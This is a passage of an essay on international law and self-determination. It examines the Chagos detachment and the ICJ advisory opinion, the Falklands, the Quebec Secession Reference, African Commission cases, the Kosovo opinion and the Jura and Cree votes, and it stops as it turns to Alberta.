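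*UN chief urges renewed push to complete decolonization as 17 territories remain* (Mishra, 2026) reports that the United Nations list had 17 territories, with nearly two million people, in February 2026. Most are small islands, and Britain administers ten of the 17. More than 80 former colonies, with about 750 million people, have become independent since 1945.

The UN's decolonisation committee reviews the situation of a listed people every year, the state that governs them reports regularly, and the UN may send a visiting mission. None of this compels a colonial power to leave. The greater benefit is the legal status that resolution 2625 gives a colony, which is separate from that of the administering state's territory, so the colony's people can become independent without breaking up that state. Torroja Mateu (2023), in *Self-determination and Access to Independence under Current International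 Law*, argues that such a people restores its sovereignty rather than secedes. The Catalans and the Kurds cannot make that argument, so they must look for an exception to the rule that protects existing states. A listed people also has a right to its whole territory, which became the central issue in the Chagos case.

### The detachment of Chagos

The Chagos Archipelago lies in the Indian Ocean about 2,200 kilometres from Mauritius. Britain governed both from 1814 and treated the archipelago as a dependency of Mauritius, so the 1946 list covered them together. In 1964 British and American officials began discussing a military base on Diego Garcia, the largest of the islands. Mauritius was moving towards independence, and Britain wanted to separate the archipelago from it before then.

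The International Court of Justice's *Separation of the Chagos (Advisory Opinion)* (2019) recounts what happened next, largely from British files. Mauritian ministers came to London in September 1965 to negotiate independence. Their premier, Seewoosagur Ramgoolam, offered a 99-year lease of the islands. Britain refused because the Americans wanted the islands detached from Mauritius. On 22 September an aide to Prime Minister Harold Wilson wrote that the object of the next day's meeting with Ramgoolam was "to frighten him with hope". Ramgoolam was to hope for independence and to fear that he might not get it unless he was "sensible" about Chagos.

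Wilson told Ramgoolam that he could go home with independence or without it, and that Britain could detach Diego Garcia by agreement or by order. Ramgoolam accepted in principle that day, and his Council of Ministers confirmed the deal in November. Britain promised up to £3 million and the return of the islands once it no longer needed them for defence. The International Court of Justice also recounts that the Foreign Office believed Britain could act without Mauritian consent, but that obtaining it would greatly weaken criticism at the UN.

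Britain then made the archipelago a new colony, the British Indian Ocean Territory. The Foreign Office advised that the islands had "virtually no permanent inhabitants". *Decolonisation Revisited and the Obligation not to divide a Non-Self-Governing Territory* (Summers, 2019) puts the population in 1965 at between 1,500 and 1,800. Many islanders were descendants of enslaved people whom planters had brought from Mozambique and Madagascar in the early nineteenth century to work on coconut plantations.

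Between 1967 and 1973, Britain removed all the islanders. It barred those who were away from returning and shipped out the rest, mostly to Mauritius, where many lived in severe poverty. In *Legal Consequences of the Separation of the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius*, Fraser quotes an islander who remembered that the supply ships stopped coming and that people then had to board a vessel in the dark so that they could not see their island.

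The Chagossian Olivier Bancoult won a judgment in 2000 that struck down the ban on residence. Britain repealed the ban for the outer islands but not for Diego Garcia, and in 2004 it used royal prerogative powers to close the whole archipelago again. Bancoult challenged the closure and won in two courts, but lost in 2008 in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. In 2016 the government decided against resettlement, citing feasibility, security and cost.

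### The Court's reasoning

The General Assembly asked the Court in 2017 whether Britain had lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius. Britain objected that this was a sovereignty dispute between itself and Mauritius, which no court could settle without Britain's consent. The judges replied that the Assembly wanted guidance on decolonisation, a process it had supervised for decades. Joan Donoghue, the only judge to dissent on the substance, thought the opinion bypassed Britain's refusal of consent.

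Britain and the United States argued that self-determination became binding law only in 1970, with resolution 2625. The judges relied mainly on resolution 1514 to show that the right was already law before the detachment. No state that took part in the vote on that resolution had contested the right itself, and some that abstained had objected only that putting it into practice would take time. Summers, writing before the ruling, saw a difficulty with this kind of evidence, because the majority supported a rule whose burdens fell on a minority. But requiring the colonial powers' consent would have let them veto a right meant to restrain them.

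The Court held that a colonial people's right to self-determination applies to its territory as a whole. The administering state may not detach a part unless this reflects the "freely expressed and genuine will" of the territory's people. Paragraph 6 of resolution 1514, which protects the territorial integrity of a "country", therefore protects a colony against the state that administers it. Summers notes that states never agreed on what "country" meant, so the wording alone could not settle this. The Assembly's practice was better evidence. The judges knew of no case since 1960 in which a UN body had accepted the detachment of part of a colony so that the colonial power could keep it. In December 1965 the Assembly had also asked Britain not to dismember Mauritius.

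The Court gave the Mauritian ministers' agreement to the detachment "heightened scrutiny" because Mauritius was still a colony and Britain held nearly all authority there. A government cannot make a genuine international agreement with ministers who are under its own authority. The judges concluded that the detachment was not based on the free will of the people concerned. This seems right even without the note about frightening Ramgoolam, and the note makes the conclusion hard to dispute.

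The Court found, by 13 votes to 1, that the decolonisation of Mauritius was incomplete and that Britain had to end its administration of Chagos "as rapidly as possible". Because self-determination is a duty owed to the international community as a whole (*erga omnes*), all UN members had to cooperate. In May 2019 the Assembly adopted resolution 73/295 by 116 votes to 6, with 56 abstentions, and demanded that Britain withdraw within six months.

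### The treaty of 2025

Britain replied that the opinion was only advisory, and it stayed in the islands. Its position weakened in 2021, when a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that the opinion had legal effect, according to allAfrica's *Why the Chagos Islands Deal Is Delayed* (2026). Britain opened negotiations with Mauritius in 2022.

Britain and Mauritius signed a treaty on 22 May 2025 that recognises Mauritian sovereignty over the whole archipelago and leaves Britain in control of the Diego Garcia base for 99 years, the same term that Ramgoolam had offered in 1965. His son Navin was prime minister of Mauritius when the treaty was signed. Britain would pay an average of £101 million a year in 2025–26 prices, and Mauritius could resettle the other islands but not Diego Garcia.

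The treaty is not yet in force. A bill to implement it passed the House of Commons in October 2025 but stalled in the House of Lords the following January. Opponents cited a 1966 agreement with the United States, which provides that the territory "shall remain under United Kingdom sovereignty". Chatham House's *UK ratification of the Chagos Archipelago treaty will not violate international law* (2026) argues that they misread the agreement's purpose. American opposition is a larger obstacle. President Donald Trump called the treaty an act of "great stupidity" in January 2026, although his administration had earlier welcomed it. In Reuters's *Britain has not paused Chagos Island deal ratification after US criticism* (2026), a British government spokesperson said that Britain would not proceed without American support.

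Andy Burnham, who became Britain's prime minister in July 2026, met Navin Ramgoolam in Antigua on 4 November. They agreed only to work on a shared plan by the end of the year, according to The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026). On 27 November the Mauritian foreign minister, Dhananjay Ramful, said that his government would otherwise choose "another course of action", according to Asianet Newsable's *Mauritius Sets December Deadline for Chagos Archipelago Agreement Deal* (2026). The most likely action is a lawsuit, since Ramgoolam had already warned Britain that legal action would become inevitable. Almost eight years after the Court told Britain to leave as rapidly as possible, the timing depends heavily on the United States.

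### The people nobody asked

On the morning of the signing, Bertrice Pompe, a British citizen born on Diego Garcia, won an injunction that briefly stopped it. According to TRT World's *'Completing decolonisation'*, she criticised the deal for excluding Chagossians. A judge lifted the injunction within hours because delay would harm British interests. The ceremony went ahead, and Navin Ramgoolam announced that the two countries were completing decolonisation.

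Pompe's complaint is about who counts as the people. The Court recognised the right to self-determination of the people of Mauritius, most of whom had never seen Chagos. The islanders had no separate say in the detachment, the Court's proceedings or the treaty.

Under international law, the right to self-determination belongs to the people of the whole non-self-governing territory. Chagos was part of Mauritius when Britain detached it, so the Chagossians are part of the Mauritian people. The Court treated their return as a human rights issue that the Assembly should address while decolonisation was being completed.

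This rule makes sense because a colonial power could otherwise treat any inhabited part of a colony as a separate people, hold a vote where it expected to win, and keep that part. In 1974 the Comoros, a French archipelago, voted overwhelmingly for independence, but almost two-thirds of voters on one island, Mayotte, voted against. France counted the votes island by island and kept Mayotte, despite repeated condemnation by the Assembly. If Britain had held a vote in Chagos, the voters would have been plantation workers on islands where Britain controlled the supply ships.

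But the rule does not show that asking the Chagossians would have been wrong. In the same year as the Comoros vote, the people of the Ellice Islands voted to separate from the Gilbert Islands, which were part of the same British colony. A UN mission observed the vote, and the Ellice Islands became independent as Tuvalu. The UN can evidently accept a separate vote in part of a colony when the colonial power is not using it to keep the territory. The Court noted that the Assembly has some discretion over how a people exercises self-determination. The Assembly could have used that discretion to call for a consultation of the Chagossians, but it did not do so.

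The legal answer also assumes that Mauritius could speak for the islanders, and its record on this is poor. In 1972 it accepted £650,000 from Britain to settle the cost of resettling them. Under an agreement of July 1982, Britain paid a further £4 million, and the Mauritian government promised to get a signed renunciation of claims from each member of the Chagossian community in Mauritius. To collect the money, 1,344 islanders signed or thumbprinted a form giving up their right to return. The form was in legal English, with no Creole translation. The Court closely examined whether Mauritian ministers had consented freely in 1965, but nobody has examined as closely whether Chagossians consent to Mauritian rule.

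Which people the islanders belong to also depends partly on chance. Britain ran Chagos from Mauritius because that suited its administrators. It had governed the Seychelles from Mauritius too, until it made them a separate colony in 1903. If it had moved Chagos to the Seychelles at the same time, the same rule would have made the islanders part of the Seychellois people, with no change in how they lived.

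None of this supports British sovereignty. If the Chagossians are a separate people, Britain wronged them more directly than it wronged Mauritius, and owes them a return to the islands and a choice among the outcomes in resolution 1541. British politicians have often invoked the Chagossians' wishes for other purposes. According to allAfrica's article, successive governments set the islanders' interests against those of Mauritius to protect British control.

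The Chagossians also disagree among themselves. Pompe opposed the treaty, while Bancoult, who leads a large group in Mauritius, supported it. A vote would need a voter roll of people now scattered across Mauritius, the Seychelles and Britain, many of them born in exile, and its result is hard to predict. In January 2026 the House of Lords added a referendum of Chagossians to the bill. Ministers had the Commons remove it on the ground that a referendum could not reopen a concluded agreement between states, as E-International Relations' *Will the Chagos Deal Survive?* (2026) explains. This reason is weak because the same government had chosen to conclude the agreement without a referendum. Mauritius's acting president spoke in October of "meaningful Chagossian participation", according to Anews' *Mauritius says Chagos sovereignty brings responsibilities toward Chagossians* (2026), but helping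 to carry out a settlement gives Chagossians much less say than choosing whether to accept it.

### The Falkland Islands

On 16 December 1965, the day it asked Britain not to dismember Mauritius, the General Assembly adopted resolution 2065 on the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic that Argentina claims as the Malvinas. The islands had been on the list since 1946. The resolution invited Britain and Argentina to negotiate, bearing in mind the "interests" of the population. It did not use the word "wishes" or call for the islanders to choose their status. In 1985 the Assembly voted down British amendments that would have added self-determination to a later resolution.

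Argentina argues that Britain expelled the Argentine authorities from the Falkland Islands in 1833 and settled the islands with British people. On this view, the residents are an extension of the colonial power and not a colonised people, so the principle that applies is Argentina's territorial integrity. Britain replies that the residents are the people of a listed territory and that some of their families have lived there for nine generations. In March 2013 the residents voted by 1,513 to 3 to remain a British overseas territory.

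Resolution 1541 gives Argentina some help because the people of the Falkland Islands, though geographically separate from Britain, are not very distinct from the British in ethnicity or culture. The Court has also acknowledged that the Assembly sometimes did not consult a population because it did not regard them as a people. The Chagos opinion helps Argentina less than it may seem. Under it, a colonial power may not split a colony before independence, but Argentina was already independent in 1833. Its claim depends on who held the islands then, which the opinion does not address.

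The stronger objection to Argentina's view is that it holds the residents responsible for what a navy did almost two centuries ago. Many Argentines also descend from nineteenth-century settlers, and few people think this disqualifies them from self-government. The fear of rewarding colonisation is reasonable when the settlers are recent or have displaced a people who want to return. The Falklands had no Indigenous population in 1833, and the Argentine settlement there was small and new.

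The Falklands also make Britain's conduct in Chagos harder to defend. When Argentina invaded in 1982, Britain fought a war to restore a government that about 1,800 islanders wanted. Britain had removed roughly as many people from Chagos. The Argentine forces surrendered on 14 June, and on 7 July Britain signed the agreement with Mauritius that led to the thumbprints.

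## Quebec, Kosovo and self-government without a right to leave

Most groups that now want their own state live inside an existing one, so the United Nations list does not help them. Quebec, a mainly French-speaking province of Canada, is the best-known example. On 30 October 1995, its voters voted on whether Quebec should become sovereign after offering Canada a new economic and political partnership. The No side won with 50.58 per cent, a margin of about 54,000 votes. Days earlier, the Cree and Inuit of northern Quebec had held their own votes and overwhelmingly refused to leave Canada with the province.

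If the Yes side had won, the bill behind the referendum would have let Quebec declare independence even if talks with Canada failed. In 1996 the Canadian government asked the country's highest court for an advisory opinion on three questions:

- Could Quebec's institutions take the province out of Canada unilaterally under the Constitution?
- Did international law, including the right of self-determination, entitle them to do so?
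- If the two bodies of law conflicted, which would prevail in Canada?

Quebec's government refused to take part in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998), so the judges appointed a lawyer, André Joli-Cœur, to argue the other side. All nine judges answered no to the first two questions, and the third did not arise.

### Two majorities and a duty to negotiate

Canada's Constitution neither allows nor forbids secession. The judges treated secession as a constitutional amendment, though a drastic one, so Quebec would have to negotiate it with the federal government and the other provinces. A referendum has no legal effect of its own, so Quebec could not secede by a vote alone.

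The Supreme Court of Canada held that if a clear majority of Quebecers answered a clear question in favour of leaving, the other governments in the federation would have a binding duty to negotiate, but no duty to agree. The judges rejected the view that the rest of Canada would have to accept secession and could bargain only over the details. They reasoned that talks with a fixed outcome are not negotiations, and that nobody could separate the outcome from details such as the national debt, borders and the protection of minorities. They also rejected the view that the rest of Canada could carry on as if nothing had happened, because that would give democracy no weight. They declined to say what would follow if the talks failed.

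The judges gave an unusual answer to Jennings's problem of who the people are. They recognised "two legitimate majorities", one in Quebec and one in Canada as a whole, and held that neither overrides the other. They could avoid choosing between the two because their ruling only required governments to negotiate.

But the judges left politicians, who are parties to the dispute, to decide what counts as a clear majority and a clear question. As the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Reference re Secession of Quebec in Context* (2012) notes, the judgment prompted federal and Quebec legislation. The two laws, both passed in 2000, conflict. Under the federal Clarity Act, the House of Commons decides whether the question and the majority are clear. It must reject a question that obscures the choice by adding some other arrangement with Canada, as the 1995 question arguably did. Under Quebec's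 law, half of the valid votes plus one is enough.

The judges also ruled out court supervision of the talks, so the main outside pressure would come from foreign governments, which would be more likely to recognise Quebec if it had negotiated properly and been unreasonably refused. Joli-Cœur had argued that Quebec could secede in fact, whatever the law, if it took effective control of its territory. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that this might happen but denied that it would create a right, because that would mean "the law may be broken as long as it can be broken successfully".

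### Why the judges did not define a people

The judges accepted that in international law a "people" can be only part of a state's population, because the right to self-determination would otherwise largely duplicate the protection that states already have. They also accepted that much of Quebec's population shares the features of a people, such as a language and a culture. They left open whether Quebecers are a people, whether such a people would include everyone in the province, and what position its Indigenous peoples held, because they found that even a people would have no right to leave Canada in Quebec's circumstances.

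This was prudent, and it let the judges avoid a question that Stephen Scott, a lawyer who appeared in the case, had raised elsewhere. He asked whether groups within Quebec could secede from Quebec if Quebec could secede from Canada, and where the borders would then be.

The Supreme Court of Canada reasoned that a people normally exercises its right to self-determination internally, within an existing state. A state can keep its territory whole if its government represents all the people or peoples living there, equally and without discrimination, and respects self-determination in its internal arrangements. The judges thought Canada easily met this standard. Quebecers had served as prime minister for close to 40 of the previous 50 years, and both the prime minister and the chief justice were then from Quebec. The judges also held that the long failure to agree on constitutional amendments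 did not amount to a denial of self-determination.

This evidence shows that Quebecers could hold high office, but less about self-government. Pierre Trudeau, a Quebecer who was prime minister for more than 15 of those years, fiercely opposed Quebec nationalism. In 1982 he brought in a constitutional settlement that Quebec's government had rejected. The province's legislature is better evidence for the judges' conclusion. It controls education and health care, and it called two referendums on independence without needing Ottawa's permission.

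The judges named two situations in which a people may choose independence: colonial rule, and foreign subjugation, domination or exploitation, for example under military occupation. They also considered a third, remedial secession, in which a people that cannot exercise its right to self-determination within the state leaves as a last resort. The Åland rapporteurs had allowed for this in 1921. The judges said it was unclear whether international law had accepted it, and they did not decide because Quebec did not come close to meeting the threshold. But in their summary three paragraphs later, they listed all three situations and described the people in each as entitled to external self-determination. A secessionist movement can therefore quote the summary in support of a right that the judges had declined to confirm.

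### The saving clause

The argument for remedial secession relies heavily on the saving clause in resolution 2625. Under this clause, nothing in the resolution's account of self-determination authorises or encourages the break-up of a state that respects the equal rights and self-determination of peoples, and so has "a government representing the whole people belonging to the territory", without distinction as to race, creed or colour.

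On the permissive reading, the condition protects only states with representative governments, so a state that excludes a people from government loses its protection, and that people may leave. Otherwise it is hard to see why the drafters attached a condition. The Canadian judges found some support for this reading in the Vienna Declaration of 1993, which widened the condition to representation "without distinction of any kind".

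On the restrictive reading, the clause never permits secession. Refusing to authorise the break-up of well-governed states does not imply authorising the break-up of badly governed ones. The reference to race and colour also reflects governments' concern in 1970 with white minority rule in South Africa and Rhodesia. They wanted majority rule over the whole of each country. When South Africa promoted separate states for its black population, the General Assembly refused to recognise them.

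State practice mostly supports the restrictive reading. In 1971, after a party from East Pakistan won a national election, Pakistan's army kept it out of office and killed civilians on an enormous scale. The people of East Pakistan had as strong a claim to secede as any, but they gained independence as Bangladesh because India's army defeated Pakistan's, and the UN admitted the new state only in 1974, after Pakistan had recognised it. The saving clause leaves room for a right of remedial secession, but it is too indirect to create one by itself.

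### Katanga and Southern Cameroons

The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, a 1981 treaty, gives all peoples a right to self-determination. The Charter's commission hears claims based on this right, which cannot be brought under the UN's complaints procedure.

In 1992 the president of the Katangese Peoples' Congress asked the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights to recognise the independence of Katanga, a mining province of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) that had broken away from 1960 to 1963. In *Katangese Peoples' Congress v. Zaire* (1995), the commission assumed that the Katangese could hold the right to self-determination, and thought it didn't matter whether they were one ethnic group or several. It listed independence, federalism and local government among the forms self-determination can take, but held that Katanga had to choose one that kept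 Zaire whole, because it had no evidence that Zaire had violated human rights gravely enough to call its territorial integrity into question or had denied the Katangese a part in government.

The Congress had alleged no specific violations, so it was bound to lose. But there was little reason to assume that Zaire let its people take part in government. Mobutu Sese Seko had ruled since 1965, for most of that time through a single party, and he gave people in every province little say. A test based on discrimination against one people works badly when a government excludes nearly everyone.

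Southern Cameroons had a stronger case. Britain administered the territory for the UN until 1961, when a UN plebiscite let voters choose between joining Nigeria and joining the Republic of Cameroon, which had been under French rule, but did not offer separate independence. They chose Cameroon, and the two formed a federation that became a unitary state in 1972. Conferences of English speakers in 1993 and 1994 demanded constitutional change, starting with a return to federation. According to the complainants, the government ignored these demands, and activists began to seek independence.

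Fourteen English-speaking Cameroonians brought the claim that the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights decided in *Kevin Mgwanga Gunme et al v Cameroon* (2009). Cameroon argued that only the legacy of British administration set the English speakers apart, since the region's ethnic groups belonged to wider cultural areas. The Commission disagreed and, using the UNESCO experts' list as a guide, found that they were a people with a common history, language, territory and political outlook. It gave most weight to their identifying themselves as a people. A colonial border had evidently helped to make them one within a few decades.

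The commissioners found that Cameroon had violated ten articles of the Charter, including those on life, liberty and the equality of peoples, but they still refused secession. The Katanga test required both massive violations and a denial of participation in government, and English speakers had seats in the National Assembly, at least through an opposition party. The commissioners told the complainants' organisations to abandon secessionism and become political parties, and told the government to hold constructive dialogue with them.

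The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights left it unclear whether anyone could ever pass this test. The commissioners said in one paragraph that they could not "envisage, condone or encourage" secession, but later treated the test as one that could be passed. More seriously, they made federalism and self-government depend on the will of Cameroon's entire population, and said they could not impose either. The people of Southern Cameroons therefore had a right to govern themselves only if the French-speaking majority agreed.

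Salomon, in *Self-determination in the Case Law of the African Commission*, warns against reducing self-determination to secession and examines these cases to see what else the right might include. The commissioners' list of alternatives supports this approach, but a people also needs a way to obtain one. In Southern Cameroons, the government did not reach a settlement that satisfied the movement. Lawyers and teachers began mass protests in 2016, separatists declared independence the next year, and the war that followed has killed thousands of people.

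### What the Kosovo opinion decided

Kosovo was a province of Serbia with a large Albanian majority. Serbia stripped it of its autonomy in 1989, and Serbian forces drove out hundreds of thousands of Albanians in 1999. NATO bombing forced Serbia to withdraw that year, and the UN took over the administration. Kosovo declared independence on 17 February 2008. At Serbia's request, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the declaration was in accordance with international law.

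The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 22 July 2010* (2010) reports that the judges found, by 10 votes to 4, that Kosovo's declaration of independence violated no rule of international law. The judges noted that the Canadian court had to decide whether international law gave Quebec a right to secede, while they had to decide only whether it prohibited Kosovo's declaration. They reasoned that the rule of territorial integrity applies between states and does not bind a group inside one. The Security Council had condemned declarations of independence in Southern Rhodesia and northern Cyprus, but it did so because of their connection with unlawful force or similarly grave violations. The UN's rules for administering Kosovo did not forbid the declaration either.

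The International Court of Justice did not decide whether Kosovo was a state, whether other states had acted lawfully in recognising it, or whether its people had a right to self-determination. Governments had submitted opposing arguments on remedial secession, but the court found it unnecessary to choose between them. The opinion therefore supports secession less than many secessionists claimed. A declaration of independence can break no rule of international law and still not create a state, as when a village declares itself independent. Judge Bruno Simma, who voted with the majority, criticised his colleagues for treating the lack of a prohibition as a full answer.

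Kosovo would have been a hard test of remedial secession because the worst oppression ended nine years before it declared independence in 2008, and by then Serbia had an elected government that was offering wide autonomy. A good reply is that people whom a state has expelled by force need not trust its later offers, but this makes it hard to say when a remedial right would ever expire. Many of the states that recognised Kosovo avoided the problem by calling it a unique case.

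### Whether states agreed to an internal right

Torroja Mateu thinks both courts misdescribed the law. She argues that only states can make international law, so lawyers should look for what states agreed when they adopted the main texts in the 1960s and 1970s. On her account, states gave the right to internal self-determination to the whole population of a state, which may decide the status of its territory without discrimination, and they tacitly ruled out secession. On this view, scholars created the right of separate peoples inside a state to govern themselves, and possibly to secede if the state refuses, and the Canadian judgment helped to spread it.

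UN treaty bodies have taken a broader view. In its *General Recommendation 21* (1996), the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination recognised an internal aspect of self-determination, which it linked to every citizen's right to take part in public affairs, but it found no general right to secede. The Human Rights Committee has asked Canada and other states how Indigenous peoples within their borders exercise the right in Article 1 of the covenants. But the committees' members are independent experts, and Torroja can fairly object that their views do not amount to state consent.

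When India joined the covenants in 1979, it declared that self-determination applied only to peoples under foreign domination. France, West Germany and the Netherlands objected, which shows that they thought the right extended beyond colonies, but their objections are compatible with Torroja's view that it belongs to whole populations. The UN's 2007 declaration on Indigenous peoples is better evidence against her. It is not binding, but most states voted for it, so it is hard to call it a scholars' invention. Her criticism is much stronger for groups such as the Quebecers or the Catalans, because states have endorsed nothing comparable for them.

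### Participation without exit

Even if a right to internal self-determination exists, it may give a permanent minority little power. The Southern Cameroons complainants alleged that their region held 35 of the 180 seats in the National Assembly when its population justified 40. With 40 seats, the region would still have lost every vote on which the French-speaking members voted together. The African commissioners treated representation as a reason to refuse secession, but representation had not secured serious consideration of the region's constitutional demands.

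Quebec has a similar share of the seats in Canada's House of Commons, 78 of 343, and far more influence. One reason is that the federal parliament cannot on its own abolish the province's legislature or take back its powers. Another is that everyone knows Quebec might vote to leave, much as Finland knew that Åland might get a plebiscite.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan has argued against making secession easy, because a rich region could threaten to leave whenever it lost a vote, and governments would refuse to grant autonomy for fear that it would lead to independence. These are serious objections to an unconditional right to secede. They are weaker objections to a duty to negotiate like Canada's, which gives a minority some leverage without letting it dictate the result. But that duty comes from Canada's Constitution, and international law has no general equivalent.

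### Quebec after the election of 2026

The Parti Québécois, which called the referendums of 1980 and 1995, returned to power on 5 October 2026. It won 59 of the 127 seats in Quebec's legislature, according to Narcity's *QuickQuotes* (2026), five short of a majority. Québec solidaire, a smaller party that also supports independence, won nine. Narcity's *Five takeways from Quebec election as Parti Québécois forms minority government* reports that together they hold a majority of the seats on just over 40 per cent of the vote. They may be able to call a referendum, but winning it would be much harder. The political scientist Daniel Béland put support for independence at about 30 per cent in Daily Sabah's *Separatists win in French-speaking Quebec, eye Canada exit*.

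The new premier, Paul St-Pierre Plamondon, had promised during the campaign to pursue a referendum even without a majority, according to MTL Blog's *The PQ will pursue a Quebec referendum* (2026). After the election he said it was not an immediate priority. He has ruled out a referendum before Donald Trump's term as US president ends in January 2029, according to ABC Color's *Quebec acusa a Ottawa de abusar de sus poderes* (2026). The next scheduled Quebec election is in October 2030, which leaves less than two years for a referendum if his minority government lasts that long. His opening speech to the legislature on 2 December did not announce one, according to NetNewsLedger's *Quebec premier sets out affordability and service priorities in opening speech* (2026).

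In that speech he accused the federal government of abusing its powers and said that belonging to Canada "dooms us to decline", according to Global News' *Quebec premier promises in speech to cut immigration, defend province against Ottawa*. Under the 1998 judgment, such complaints would not give Quebec a right to leave, since a province that has just elected a separatist government plainly has access to political power. Quebec could oblige the rest of Canada to negotiate only if a clear majority voted to leave. If 50.58 per cent voted Yes next time, the result would count as a victory under Quebec's law, but the House of Commons could decide that the majority was not clear and refuse to negotiate.

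## Jura, the Crees, Alberta and peoples inside peoples

Stephen Scott's question about groups inside Quebec also applies within each of those groups. If a majority of Quebecers may take their province out of Canada, a majority of the Crees in northern Quebec could use the same argument to leave Quebec, and a Cree village that disagreed could use it against the other Crees. The argument sets no minimum size for a group, so even a single household could use it. Biafra had this problem with its Efik, Ibibio and Ijaw populations.

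This regress shows only that a right to leave needs a stopping point, though opponents of secession often treat it as a refutation of the right. They argue that because nobody wants a state for every household, nobody should take the first step. Switzerland let the regress continue for half a century in the Jura, a region of the canton of Bern, and it stopped at the commune, the smallest unit of Swiss local government.

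### Three rounds of voting in the Jura

The Congress of Vienna gave the Jura to Bern in 1815. Most people in Bern spoke German and were Protestant. The Jura's three northern districts were mostly French-speaking and Catholic, three southern districts were mostly French-speaking and Protestant, and Laufen was mostly German-speaking and Catholic. A separatist movement emerged after Bern's parliament refused in 1947 to let a French-speaking minister run the public works department.

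In March 1970 Bern's voters approved, by about 90,000 to 14,000, a constitutional amendment that set out a series of votes. The seven Jura districts would first vote together on forming a new canton. If they voted yes, a fifth of the electors in a district could demand a second vote on whether that district should stay with Bern. Communes along the new boundary could then demand a third vote on whether to switch sides.

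In the first vote, on 23 June 1974, just under 52 per cent chose a new canton.

| District | For a new canton, 1974 | Against | Canton in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delémont | 11,070 | 2,948 | Jura |
| Franches-Montagnes | 3,573 | 1,058 | Jura |
| Porrentruy | 9,603 | 4,566 | Jura |
| Moutier | 7,069 | 9,330 | divided between Bern and Jura |
| La Neuveville | 931 | 1,776 | Bern |
| Courtelary | 3,123 | 10,260 | Bern |
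| Laufen | 1,433 | 4,119 | Basel-Landschaft |
| All seven | 36,802 | 34,057 | |

If this vote had been final, a majority of 2,745 votes would have taken the three southern districts out of the canton of Bern, although about two-thirds of their voters had voted against leaving. The southern districts voted again on 16 March 1975 and chose to stay, with about 77 per cent in favour in Courtelary, 66 per cent in La Neuveville and 56 per cent in Moutier.

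The communes voted that autumn. Eight in Moutier district joined the new canton, while the town of Moutier stayed with Bern by a few hundred votes. Roggenburg, a German-speaking commune in Delémont district, chose Bern. The Swiss electorate approved the new canton of Jura in September 1978, with 82 per cent in favour, and the canton came into being on 1 January 1979. Laufen initially stayed with Bern. It voted against joining Basel-Landschaft in 1983, but Switzerland's highest court annulled the vote because Bern's government had secretly funded one side. In 1989 Laufen voted narrowly to join.

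The separatists never accepted the later votes. In their view the people of the Jura had decided in 1974, and Bern had then split them. Critics of France made a similar complaint over Mayotte, which France kept because the island had voted to stay French. But Bern had published its rules four years before the first vote, whereas France decided what its island-by-island count would mean only after the Comoros had voted. The southern districts also voted separately on their own future, so nobody had to infer their wishes from their part of the result in a wider referendum.

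### Moutier changes canton

The town of Moutier, with about 7,300 people, remained divided. In a consultative vote in 1998 it chose Bern by 41 votes. In 2012 the governments of Bern and Jura agreed to hold a final round of votes. In 2013 about 72 per cent of voters in the Bernese Jura rejected a plan to work towards a joint canton, but Moutier voted in favour, which entitled it to a separate vote.

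In June 2017 Moutier chose Jura by 137 votes. A Bernese official annulled the result, and a court upheld her decision, because the town's authorities had campaigned improperly and there were doubts about the voter roll. In the repeat vote on 28 March 2021, 2,114 people voted for Jura and 1,740 for Bern. Moutier changed canton on 1 January 2026. Two neighbouring communes, Belprahon and Sorvilier, had voted in 2017 to stay with Bern.

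Three features of the procedure limited the regress. In the later rounds, communes could choose only between existing cantons and the new one, so no commune could become a canton by itself. In 1975 a commune also had to border the canton it wanted to join, so Vellerat, a village of about 70 people, had to wait until 1996 to join Jura. Finally, no part of a commune could vote separately, so the roughly 45 per cent of Moutier's voters who chose Bern in 2021 could not keep their own streets in the canton.

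The stakes were also low, which probably mattered more than the rules. People in Moutier kept their Swiss citizenship, their currency and their seats in the national parliament, and anyone who disliked the result could move a few kilometres to the other canton. Even so, militants carried out arson and bomb attacks over several decades. The procedure took half a century to settle a canton's boundary, and it would face much greater strain if the losing side ended up in a foreign country.

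### The Crees and Inuit in 1995

Quebec's government did not offer its northern peoples a separate vote. The Crees, then about 12,000 people, organised their own on 24 October 1995, six days before the provincial referendum. The ballot question was whether they consented "as a people" to Quebec separating them and their territory from Canada if the province voted Yes. About 77 per cent of eligible Crees voted, and 96 per cent of them voted no. The Inuit voted two days later on whether Quebec should become sovereign, and about 95 per cent voted no.

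The Grand Council of the Crees set out the legal case that month in *Sovereign Injustice* (1995). The Council argued that if Quebecers were a people with a right to choose, so were the Crees, and Quebec could not claim that right while denying it to them. It also relied on the James Bay and Northern Quebec Agreement of 1975, a treaty among the Crees, the Inuit, Quebec and Canada. The treaty gave the federal government lasting duties, and the other parties could not change it without Cree consent.

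The history of Quebec's border also helped the Crees. Canada added most of northern Quebec to the province in 1898 and 1912 without asking the people who lived there, and those additions make up more than half of Quebec's present area. Quebec received this land as a Canadian province, so it has a rather weak claim to take it out of Canada as ancestral territory.

Quebec had an answer from five prominent international lawyers, Thomas Franck, Rosalyn Higgins, Alain Pellet, Malcolm Shaw and Christian Tomuschat. In 1992 they advised a committee of the province's legislature that Canada's Constitution prevented anyone from changing Quebec's borders without its consent before independence, and that international law would protect those borders afterwards. They also said Indigenous peoples would keep their rights inside Quebec but could not secede from it.

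The Crees, however, wanted their territory to stay in Canada if Quebec seceded. They were not asking for a new state. The lawyers treat this refusal to leave as a second secession, which makes the regress look worse than it is. If the inner group can only stay with the old state or join the new one, its vote can move the border between them but cannot create another country. The southern Jura districts had the same choice.

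If Yes had won the 1995 referendum, Quebec and the Crees would have claimed the same land, Quebec with the support of a majority of its voters and the Crees with the nearly unanimous support of their people. The Supreme Court of Canada's 1998 judgment left the Crees' status open but made borders a subject for negotiation.

### First Nations and the Alberta petition

In Alberta, Indigenous peoples went to court before the vote. First Nations (Indigenous peoples in Canada other than the Inuit and Métis) signed Treaties 6, 7 and 8 with the Crown between 1876 and 1899. Canada created the province in 1905, largely on the land those treaties cover.

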